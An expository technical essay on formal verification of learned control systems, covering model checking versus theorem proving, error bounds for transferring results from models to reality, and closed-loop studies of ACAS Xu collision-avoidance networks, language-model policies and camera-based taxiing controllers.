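# Checking Learned AI Systems by Examining and Simulating Models

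## Checking a model and proving a theorem

Verifying an AI system means establishing that it has a stated property, for example that an aircraft controller never steers off the runway, or that a delivery robot fails on fewer than one trip in a hundred. Engineers can write axioms that describe the system and derive the property from them by rules of inference, which gives a proof. They can also build a model, which represents the system as states and steps between them, and examine the model instead of the system. Both methods predate today's AI and come from work on circuits and ordinary programs, where people can write the model by hand.

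Learned systems make modelling harder. A neural network that steers a robot acts in kitchens, streets and offices that nobody can describe completely, so researchers often fit a model to recorded data instead of building one by hand. Many of these fitted models are world models, which predict the results of an action, and the research programme Guaranteed Safe AI aims to prove properties of them. Transfer is the step from showing that a property holds in a model, whether hand-built or learned, to concluding that it holds in the real system. This step succeeds only under certain conditions.

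### Two routes to a verdict

Most logics have a proof theory, used for proving theorems, and a model theory, used for checking models. Proof theory gives rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. For example, from "if the alarm sounds, the door unlocks" and "the alarm sounds", a reasoner may derive "the door unlocks", whatever the words mean. Model theory defines when a sentence is true in a particular structure, which we can check by examining the structure. For example, we can look at the numbers to find that "every number has a larger one" is true in the natural numbers but false in the numbers from one to ten.

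Computer scientists began proving programs correct by hand in the 1960s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, recall that the work was tedious and that proofs for large programs were too hard to construct. Their alternative, model checking, dates from the early 1980s. It takes a finite graph of states and a property about change over time, such as "nothing bad ever happens", and searches the graph until it determines whether the property holds. If it does not, most model checkers print a counterexample, a path through the model that violates the property. For properties written in one widely used logic of time, the search takes time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the formula. But ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states, and Clarke and colleagues say that listing states one by one is comfortable only up to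 about a million. Methods that store sets of states compactly can handle much larger graphs.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases. Rushby (1995), in *Model Checking and Other Ways of Automating Formal Methods*, describes how Seungjoon Park of Stanford checked a protocol that keeps processors' memories consistent. Park first debugged the protocol by listing its states for three processors, then proved it correct for any number of processors.

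### The case for checking models of agents

The standard way to represent an agent's knowledge in AI was a list of formulas, and the agent counted as knowing a fact if the fact could be proved from the list. *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto* (Halpern and Vardi, 1991) argued for replacing the list with a model and checking in the model whether the agent knows a fact. In this approach, the main work is finding a model that represents the agent's knowledge well.

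The clearest explanation of the lookup comes from a later paper, *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Logic in Computer Science* (Halpern, Harper and colleagues, 2001), which uses the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot's sensor readings make up its local state. If the robot is uncertain about its position, its true position is part of the environment's state. The robot knows a fact when the fact is true in every possible situation where its local state is the same as it is now. For example, it knows that it is not on the stairs if there is no reachable state in which it has its current sensor readings and is on the stairs. A computer can check this by going through the states, without using any axioms about knowledge.

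Checking a model is attractive partly because it takes less work than proving a theorem. A proof has to establish that the conclusion holds in every structure that fits the axioms, whereas a check deals with one structure. Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, write that attempts to verify concrete systems by theorem proving in logics of knowledge drew little attention, partly because some of those logics are so complex. Model checking for these logics also took a while to catch on. They date the first contribution to 1999, and tools followed that could check statements such as "whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not". Work in this area continues, and *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies MCK, one of these tools, to protocols by which computers reach agreement although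 some of them may be faulty.

One objection to checking a model is that somebody has to supply the structure. When only a few facts are known, many structures fit them, and picking one adds information that nobody has. A proof from the facts alone avoids this problem, and theorists have continued to study proof-based agents, which act on what they can prove about each other's programs. In *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, Pnueli thought that only a combination of the two methods would cope with very complex systems.

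Psychologists have had a version of the same dispute. *Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) defends the theory that people reason by simulating possibilities, not by applying unconscious formal rules. According to the theory, a person who hears that Pat visited England or Italy or both builds three mental models, one for each way the sentence could be true. The person rejects a conclusion if they find a model of the premises in which it is false. The models leave out what is false, so the model for England alone does not represent that Pat did not visit Italy. This reduces the load on working memory but, the theory predicts, also produces systematic fallacies. Other psychologists hold that everyday reasoning is probabilistic. Given "some Greeks are men" and "some men are athletes", many people infer that some Greeks are athletes, which does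 not follow. Psychologists who hold the probabilistic view count this inference as a success, because the conclusion has some probability of being true.

### A delivery robot, checked both ways

Take a robot that carries parcels on one floor of a building. A hand-built model of it has five states, one for each place where the robot can be, and the robot starts at the dock. These are the possible steps:

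- from the dock to the corridor
- from the corridor to the dock or the office
- from the office to the corridor
- from the landing to the corridor or the stairwell
- from the stairwell to the stairwell (the robot has fallen and stays there)

The property is that the robot never enters the stairwell.

A model checker starts with the dock and repeatedly adds any state one step away from those it has already found. It adds the corridor, then the office, and then finds no new states. The robot can reach three of the five states. The stairwell is not one of them, so the property holds.

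A proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. "The robot is not in the stairwell" fails this test because it is true on the landing but can be false one step later. The stronger statement "the robot is at the dock, in the corridor or in the office" works. It is true at the start, and each of the four steps out of those places leads back to one of them. By induction it is always true, which rules out the stairwell. Rushby lists inventing suitable invariants among the main difficulties of proving programs correct. Here the search has already found one, because the set of reachable states is an invariant. A completed model check is therefore a proof by exhaustion about this model.

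Now suppose the real building has a fire door between the corridor and the landing, and the cleaners prop it open on some evenings. A faithful model would include a step from the corridor to the landing. In that model, the search returns a counterexample (dock, corridor, landing, stairwell), and the added step breaks the invariant. The model above is the same except that it lacks this step, so the search passes and the proof goes through even though the real robot can fall down the stairs. Neither result contains an error of reasoning. The list of steps, which was the input to the search and supplied the axioms for the proof, was wrong about the building.

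Another weakness of simulation is that it follows only a sample of paths. Even if the model includes the fire door, the robot might never go through it in a hundred simulated evenings. Rushby notes that nobody can guarantee, in general, that a finite number of tests represents all of a program's behaviours, and finds extrapolating from tests especially doubtful where several components interact.

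### When a verdict carries over to reality

An overapproximation is a model that includes everything that can happen in reality and possibly more. If a "never" property holds in such a model, it also holds in reality, because every real path is also a path in the model. For example, if no path in the model reaches the stairwell, no real path does. An engineer who is unsure about the fire door should therefore include that step in the model. This can cause false alarms, since the check will now fail even if nobody ever opens the door.

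Unlike a pass, a counterexample carries over to the real system as long as that system can reproduce each step of its path, so a model can leave out a great deal and still be useful for finding one. Rushby notes that when engineers have cut a model down to a manageable size, a pass often does not extend to the original, but a bug in the small version probably indicates a bug in the large one. Someone still has to check whether the bug occurs in the real system.

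Many properties are matters of degree, and checking them requires a model with probabilities. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. The policy and the building form a closed loop, in which each action changes the robot's situation and the new situation determines the next action. With a fixed policy, this loop becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities of moving to each next state. The failure probability of one chain approximates that of another, within an error bound that depends on how much the two chains differ at a single step.

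The measure of that distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose that at every state the model's next-step distribution is within ε of the real one. The two distributions then have at least 1 − ε of their probability in common. (Take the smaller of the two probabilities for each next state and add them up.) Start the real chain and the model in the same state and draw their steps jointly, so that both make the same move whenever the draw falls in the common part. This does not alter the behaviour of either chain taken alone. At each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever they are, so they are still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. As long as they are together, either both have failed or neither has. Their failure probabilities can differ only through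 the runs in which they part, which gives

|real failure probability − model failure probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

The last step holds because there are T chances to part, each with probability at most ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the gap can be about 0.095. Under this bound, a robot that fails in 1% of runs in the model could fail in as many as about 10.5% of runs in reality. At 1,000 steps, the gap can reach 0.63. Keeping it to one percentage point over 100 steps would require an ε of about 0.0001.

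The bound cannot be improved in general. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove it under a slightly weaker condition and give a pair of chains that attain it, one that never fails and one that fails with probability ε at each step. A similar result in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards, is the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's expected total reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual version overcounts, because it adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. They correct this by tracking the common part, as in the derivation above. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01, the older formula gives an error bound of 99 out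 of a possible 100. Theirs gives just under 50, and a two-state example attains it.

### What test data and clean runs can show

The derivation assumes that ε holds at every state the chains might visit, which test data do not establish. A developer fits a model to some recorded steps and measures its error on others, which gives an average over the states in those held-back records. A model with an average error of 0.001 could be exact in 999 of 1,000 records and completely wrong in the other one. If all the robot's logs come from evenings when the fire door was shut, the average leaves out any errors the model makes when the door is open, even if a new policy often sends the robot past it. The data can also miss rare steps at states they cover well. A step with a real probability of 0.001 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 recorded visits.

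*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction. The simulation lemma assumes a limit on the largest error at any state and action, while more recent analyses measure a learned model's error over the data distribution. A bound based on error over the data distribution needs an extra term for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the policy that collected the data. This term matters a good deal in a closed loop, because a new policy leads to new states.

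The model does not have to be accurate everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states the policy visits inside the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the one-step errors along the policy's real trajectories. Either quantity would be enough, but both are hard to get. To measure the error at a state, a developer has to know what really happens next, and the model cannot provide that. The second quantity also requires real trajectories of an untried policy, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

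Sampling also adds uncertainty. Suppose a developer runs a simulation n times, independently, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million such runs.

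The rule applies only to the setting where the runs took place. In the real building, 300 clean trips support the 1% figure directly, provided that later trips are like them. In a simulator with ε = 0.001 at every state and 100 steps per run, 300 clean runs are consistent with a real failure rate of up to about 10.5%. Of that, 1 percentage point comes from the limited number of runs and 9.5 points come from the error in the model. More simulated runs would reduce the first part but not the second.

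## A learned aircraft controller in a hand-built model of flight

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft comes near, the system advises whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. Researchers tried replacing its decision table with neural networks, and those networks became a standard test case for verifying learned systems. A few short equations describe the motion of two aircraft, so people can write the model of flight by hand, and the controller is the only learned part.

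### From a table of scores to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that succeeds the one large airliners carry today. ACAS X replaces the older system's hand-written rules with a table of numbers that its designers compute from a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that the probabilities of the next state also depend on the action taken. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation. The designers divide all possible encounters into a finite grid of states, then set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing or reversing an advisory. Working backwards from the moment of collision, a computer scores each action in each state by averaging the values of the states that could come next. In flight, the system looks up the current state and takes the action with the best score.

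The ACAS Xu table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading relative to the drone, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

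The grid has 120 million points with five scores each. The designers had already thinned out the original table by a factor of 180, but Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it still took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. They trained a network to reproduce the scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space, but took 50 times as long to produce an advisory. To recover the speed, they instead trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to lost separation and five previous advisories.

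The usual measure of safety is the rate of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In ten million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found a rate of 0.0145% with the networks and 0.0147% with the table.

These networks are an early prototype, and Katz, Moss and colleagues describe neural compression as research. The standardised ACAS X logic still uses a table, so a fault in the networks is not a fault in the fielded system.

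### Properties of a single advisory

The first proofs about the 45 networks came from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, which presents an algorithm of the same name. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If we fix which of the two cases applies to every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard algorithm can decide whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. With 300 units per network, there are 2^300 combinations of cases. Reluplex puts off fixing a unit for as long as it can, and often had to fix only about a tenth of them. If it finds no forbidden input, then none exists, even between the points of the table's grid. (The implementation rounds its arithmetic, which leaves a small gap in the guarantee.)

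The researchers tested ten properties. Two require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and the solver proved both for all 42 networks to which they apply. The solver found a violation of another property, an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. It ran out of time on a property about strong turns at large vertical separation.

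All ten properties in *Reluplex* are open-loop, meaning that they concern one input and the network's output for it. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property because it depends on a sequence of advisories. The drone flies the turn, both aircraft move, and a second later a network produces a new advisory for the new positions. *Reluplex* therefore does not show whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

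### Searching backwards from near-collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop. They assumed conditions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Such an encounter could happen, so a collision under these assumptions counts against the controller. But passing the check would not show that the controller is safe when the intruder manoeuvres.

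Write x and y for an aircraft's position, vx and vy for the components of its velocity, and c for its turn rate in radians per second. With a prime for the rate of change, the flight equations are

x′ = vx, y′ = vy, vx′ = −c·vy, vy′ = c·vx.

The intruder has c = 0, and each advisory fixes the drone's c for one second. For a fixed c the equations are linear, so multiplying the state by one matrix gives the state a second later, and multiplying by the inverse gives the state a second earlier. Applying the inverse to a flat-faced block of states gives exactly the block they came from.

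Running the network backwards would be much harder, and Bak and Tran avoided it by modifying the system to round the state to a grid before the network runs. The grid spacing was at first 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. The aircraft still move continuously, but for a given previous advisory and time to lost separation, all states in one grid cell now lead to the same advisory. Running the network once per cell therefore replaces reasoning about its layers, and this works for a network of any size or design. But each additional input multiplies the number of cells, so the method suits controllers that take a few numbers as input, but not those that take camera images.

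The search goes as follows:

1. Divide all near-collisions into blocks. The first grid gives 1,267,200 of them (4 position cells, 11 drone speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories, and a choice between level flight and changing relative altitude).
2. For each block, compute the states one second earlier from which the block's advisory leads into it.
3. Run the network in every cell that these earlier states touch, and discard the cells where it outputs a different advisory.
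4. Repeat from the cells that remain, until there are none left or until one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, beyond the system's operating range.

If every block runs out of earlier states, no encounter that begins out of range ends in a near-collision, and the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a state that is out of range, it has found a complete path to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter on the original system, without rounding. If the original avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that some rounded version is safe or finds a near-collision in the original.

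A successful replay is conclusive for the original networks, but a proof for the rounded system is not, because the original networks may change their advisory inside a cell. Engineers could remove this difference by building the rounding step into the drone, so that it flies with the controller they checked.

### Collisions in the original system

Bak and Tran first tried to prove the controller safe across the whole operating range, with drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200. Their search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the original networks produced near-collisions too.

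In one case the drone flies at 114 feet per second (about 125 km/h) and the intruder at 1,100 (about 1,200 km/h). They are at the same altitude and 61,462 feet apart, with the intruder coming up from behind. The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, and according to the flight equations the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. Seven seconds in, the network outputs a weak right turn. Every later advisory is also a right turn, and together they turn the drone almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds the aircraft are 253.5 feet apart.

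None of these advisories can violate a property that the solver proved for the network, because each proof covers every input in its region. The property about an intruder directly ahead does not apply to one coming from behind, and a turn in either direction would satisfy it anyway. In another counterexample, the network outputs a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone, flying at 140 feet per second, still ends up in a near-collision.

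Proving safety requires an invariant, like the one for the delivery robot, that still holds after the aircraft have flown for a second on the network's advisory. The open-loop properties cover only the advisories in selected regions, not where the aircraft go next, so proving more of them would not supply an invariant.

With a finer grid and a narrower range of drone speeds, from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search showed that the rounded system was safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found another near-collision in the original system, with the drone at 964 feet per second. Even in the range found safe, the analysis can miss a collision because it checks for them only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder can cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in half a second. Bak and Tran note that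 known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

For comparison, they ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the relative altitude changing, the average over 100 batches was 0.07, so at least 93 of them contained none. The fastest drone in any simulated near-collision flew at 452 feet per second, less than half the speed in the case the search found.

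The grid also allows a more modest check of whether a network reproduces its table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks at every grid point of two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X tables. The networks in the best designs matched at least 97% of the entries, and a backup table stores the correct advisory for the rest. Together, the network and backup table therefore agree with the original table at every grid point, though not necessarily between grid points, and they inherit any closed-loop faults the original has. The networks made more errors on the horizontal table, probably because the bearing jumps from 180 to −180 degrees when an intruder passes directly behind. Bak and Tran suspect that the same jump contributed to one of their counterexamples, where the advisory switches from weak left to strong right as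 the bearing wraps around.

### Language models as controllers

The same approach works when a language model picks the actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a hand-built Markov decision process. A program describes the starting state in a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and extracts the action from the reply. It then does the same in every state that the chosen actions can reach. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same reply, so the result is a Markov chain. The program passes the chain to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, which computes the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on Storm.

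Gross and colleagues tested five small open language models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Taxi, a car has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes and slips sideways two times out of three. In Stock Market, a trader tries to increase its capital without going bankrupt. The last column gives the results for networks trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning.

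| Task | States reached by the language models | Failure probability, language models | Failure probability, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 6 to 11 | 0 for two, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | 4 to 17 | 0.96 to 0.98 for four, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock Market | 48 to 691 | 0 for three, 0.15 for one, no result for one after five hours | 0 |

The perfect score on Frozen Lake measured only whether the agent falls into a hole. It came from a language model whose policy reached only four states. Any route from the starting corner to the goal passes through at least seven cells, so this policy never reaches the goal.

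Newer language models handle such tasks much better, although the evidence comes from a different set-up. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), the language model writes the weights of a small network that picks the actions, instead of picking them itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro did this for Frozen Lake, Stock Market and a taxi task with passengers. All 18 networks achieved the highest success probability any policy can have, which is 0.822 on Frozen Lake.

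A further experiment required the taxi to finish two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, yet met the requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. This raised the share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The original network's many errors did not affect the outcome, but the edited network still made a few, including one the taxi could not avoid. Gross reports that one round of feedback from Storm repaired the network.

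The 2025 method covers only memoryless policies, in which the action depends on the current state alone. Checking a language model that also reads its earlier steps would require a separate state for each history, and with two possible outcomes per step there are over a million histories after 20 steps. The fixed seeds are also a restriction because language models in ordinary use often sample their replies. Gross and colleagues could not include that randomness because their software did not expose the probabilities. Querying is also slow. One language model that reasons before it answers took over four hours to answer for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

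A verdict also covers only the states in the model. All six networks written for two taxi jobs completed both with probability 1. When Gross added a third job to the model, two of the networks completed it with probability 0. Their faults were in states after the second job, where the two-job model ends.

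## A learned model of what a taxiing aircraft's camera sees

The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers as input, whereas a network that steers by camera takes an image. An aircraft's motion is as easy to write down on the ground as in the air, but nobody can write down which images its camera may produce at a given spot, because they depend on the light, the weather, skid marks, puddles and worn paint. Researchers who want to check such a controller in a closed loop therefore learn the camera part of the model from recorded images.

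### The taxiing task

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates two numbers from a picture of the taxiway. These are p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, its heading error, which is the angle in degrees between its heading and the centreline. A controller turns the estimates into a steering command. TaxiNet is still a reference point for taxiing by camera, although *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that its outputs do not show where the aircraft is on the airport.

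Much of the research uses a smaller network for the same task, which comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. A Cessna in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 taxis at 5 metres per second, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture a second. In the version that later studies check, the steering angle in degrees is

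φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with the network's estimates in place of the true p and θ. The true values change at the rates

p′ = v sin θ, θ′ = (v/L) tan φ,

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. For example, an aircraft that is 5 metres off the centreline and points straight ahead gets a steering angle of 3.7 degrees towards the centre. Because v/L is 1, this turns it by about 3.7 degrees in a second.

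Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations under four cloud conditions, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was always within about a metre of the centreline. They then searched for small changes to the images that would make it fail. Changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. With random changes, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, even with a limit of 0.035 and 5,000 tries per image. The network was most vulnerable when the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes.

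A real camera might never produce those altered images. But a check that allowed every conceivable image at every position would fail any controller that relies on its camera. A useful check needs the set of images that are plausible in each state.

### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) learned this set from 10,000 X-Plane images. The images cover positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off it, all on one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network learns to tell them from recorded ones. Their generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are extra numbers with no assigned meaning that let it make different images for the same state.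 For example, a dash of the centreline might appear in only some of those images.

The generator outputs an image and the controller takes one as input, so the researchers joined them into a single network that takes four numbers and returns a steering angle. This makes a closed-loop grid check possible, as for ACAS Xu. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angles that the joined network can output for any values of the latent variables, then used these bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

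The first property is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. The check proved this for every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. The second property is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. From any start within 10 metres of the centreline and with a heading error within 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and then stopped changing.

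These results required several simplifications. The images are grey and measure 8 by 16 pixels, which was already the input size of the network being checked. The first generator had layers that most verification tools cannot handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network of four 256-unit layers to imitate it, a technique called distillation. When they trained a simple generator in the usual adversarial way, it made only images of the gaps between dashes. If it had made only images with a dash, a check would have missed the gaps, where the network being checked is easiest to fool.

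The researchers also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because their first verification results led them to images with artefacts near the ends of the range. This is reasonable if no camera would produce such images, but it means that people decided which images were possible, when the generator was supposed to determine that.

### Distance from the recorded images

The grid check overapproximates the aircraft's motion but not the camera's images. If the camera captures an image the generator cannot make, the aircraft may follow a path missing from the model, as the delivery robot did because of the open fire door.

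Katz and colleagues therefore measured the generator's recall, which is the share of recorded images that lie within a chosen distance of a generated one. For each recorded image, a solver finds the nearest image the generator can make for the same state. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences, so turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The distilled generator had higher recall than the one that made only gaps.

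High recall does not make the generator an overapproximation. The recorded images that trained it come from a single stretch of a simulated runway, so they provide no evidence about other weather or other airports. The proof also covers only the generated images, and a recorded image close to one of them can still get a different steering command. The changes of 0.028 per pixel that steered the aircraft off the taxiway amount to a distance of at most 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. A stronger proof would cover every image within some distance of a generated one, and Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise of this kind in future work, but such a proof would still leave out conditions that nobody recorded.

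### Larger generators

The grid check also overestimates which states the aircraft can reach. It combines every steering angle found in a cell with every state in that cell, although many of these combinations cannot occur, and it rounds the result outwards to whole cells at each step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tracked which angle goes with which state and analysed two steps at a time. On the taxiing task, the original method's reachable set settled at 661 cells. Tracking the angles reduced this to 383, and analysing two steps together reduced it to 240.

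They also applied the method to a car that has to brake before it hits a stopped vehicle, with up to 24 times as many pixels per image. In one version, simulations showed that 3,463 of 10,000 cells were unsafe. Checking one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, while checking three steps together proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided. Letting the controller act 5 times a second instead of 20 made the car slightly less safe, but it cut the undecided cells to 3.5% because errors had fewer steps in which to build up. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reduces the computation differently, by checking only a sample of starting states, but all latent values for each.

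Researchers disagree about whether a generator should have latent variables. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that latent variables harm verification because they have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range of values to allow, and a wide range includes images that no camera would take. Their generator makes one image per state. They train it to produce images that lead the controller to the same action as the real ones, and to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the action. This is closer to what a safety check needs than matching every pixel. On the braking task and three simple control tasks, its bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from an adversarial generator.

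However, a generator with one image per state cannot show the same spot at both noon and dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but ties each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. A proof then applies to a stated range of conditions, which an airport can compare with its own. For taxiing, the researchers tested only the generated images, which matched held-out frames better than the adversarial generator's did. For braking, their verification procedure settled every cell with an older generator, including the 38% of the state space that earlier work had left unresolved. With their own generator, on a colour version of the task, it settled over 80%. The guarantee still depends on the generator rendering each condition accurately.

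### A table of the network's mistakes

The other way to fill the gap is to leave images out of the model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces both the camera and the network with a single confusion table, which lists how often the network mistakes each true state for another.

In a small invented example, an aircraft is either at the centre of the runway or near its edge, and a developer has run the network on 1,000 images for which the aircraft's true position is known.

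| True position | Images | Network estimates "centre" | Network estimates "edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 800 | 760 (95%) | 40 (5%) |
| Edge | 200 | 20 (10%) | 180 (90%) |

The controller goes straight when the estimate is "centre" and turns when it is "edge". With this controller, the table gives a Markov chain. From the centre, the aircraft goes straight and stays there with probability 0.95, or turns needlessly and moves to the edge with probability 0.05. From the edge, it turns and returns to the centre with probability 0.9, or goes straight and leaves the runway with probability 0.1.

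If the aircraft starts at the centre, the probability that it leaves the runway within two steps is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The probability rises to 8.7% within 20 steps and 38% within 100 steps, even though the network is right on 94% of the images.

Păsăreanu and colleagues built their table for TaxiNet itself, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The network's size does not affect the method, because the table depends only on the network's outputs. Boeing supplied 11,108 images. The researchers divided positions up to 8 metres either side of the centreline into five bands, and headings into left, straight and right. The network correctly classified 95.7% of left headings but only 51.6% of right headings, possibly because of the camera's position.

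The model checker PRISM then computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction. A reader can work out the shortest way off by hand from the published table and steering rules. An aircraft pointing straight ahead on the centreline makes a needless right turn with probability 0.27. It then goes straight instead of correcting with probability 0.20, and does so again with probability 0.17. Multiplying these gives about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps. Because the bands are coarse, this figure is less accurate for a real aircraft than for the model.

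The researchers also tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the activity inside the network matches a pattern associated with large errors in earlier tests. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. Heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on the accepted images, and the computed failure probabilities fell.

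In the chain, each new picture is an independent draw, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the guard rejects a picture because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one too. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume throughout their method that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution.

### Separate tables for light and dark

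Lighting strongly affected TaxiNet's accuracy. Watson, Alur and colleagues split the Boeing images into bright and dark sets in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers built a table and a Markov chain for each set, then combined them into sequences of two periods with 20 steps each. The results below are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

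| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

Using the single table is equivalent to sampling the lighting again at every step. It gives a failure probability ten times that of a sunny day and slightly more than half that of a dark day. Watson and colleagues warn that all these probabilities come from a high-level model and should be treated with caution, but the contrast between the conditions is large.

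They also derived a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose the aircraft's starting position is uncertain, and the next period leads to failure with probability at most ε, whether it is bright or dark. Suppose also that if the aircraft survives the period, the same is true of its new position. Then the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For TaxiNet, they proved that these conditions hold with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% over five periods. They could use ε = 0.01 if every period is bright, which lowers the five-period bound to 4.9%.

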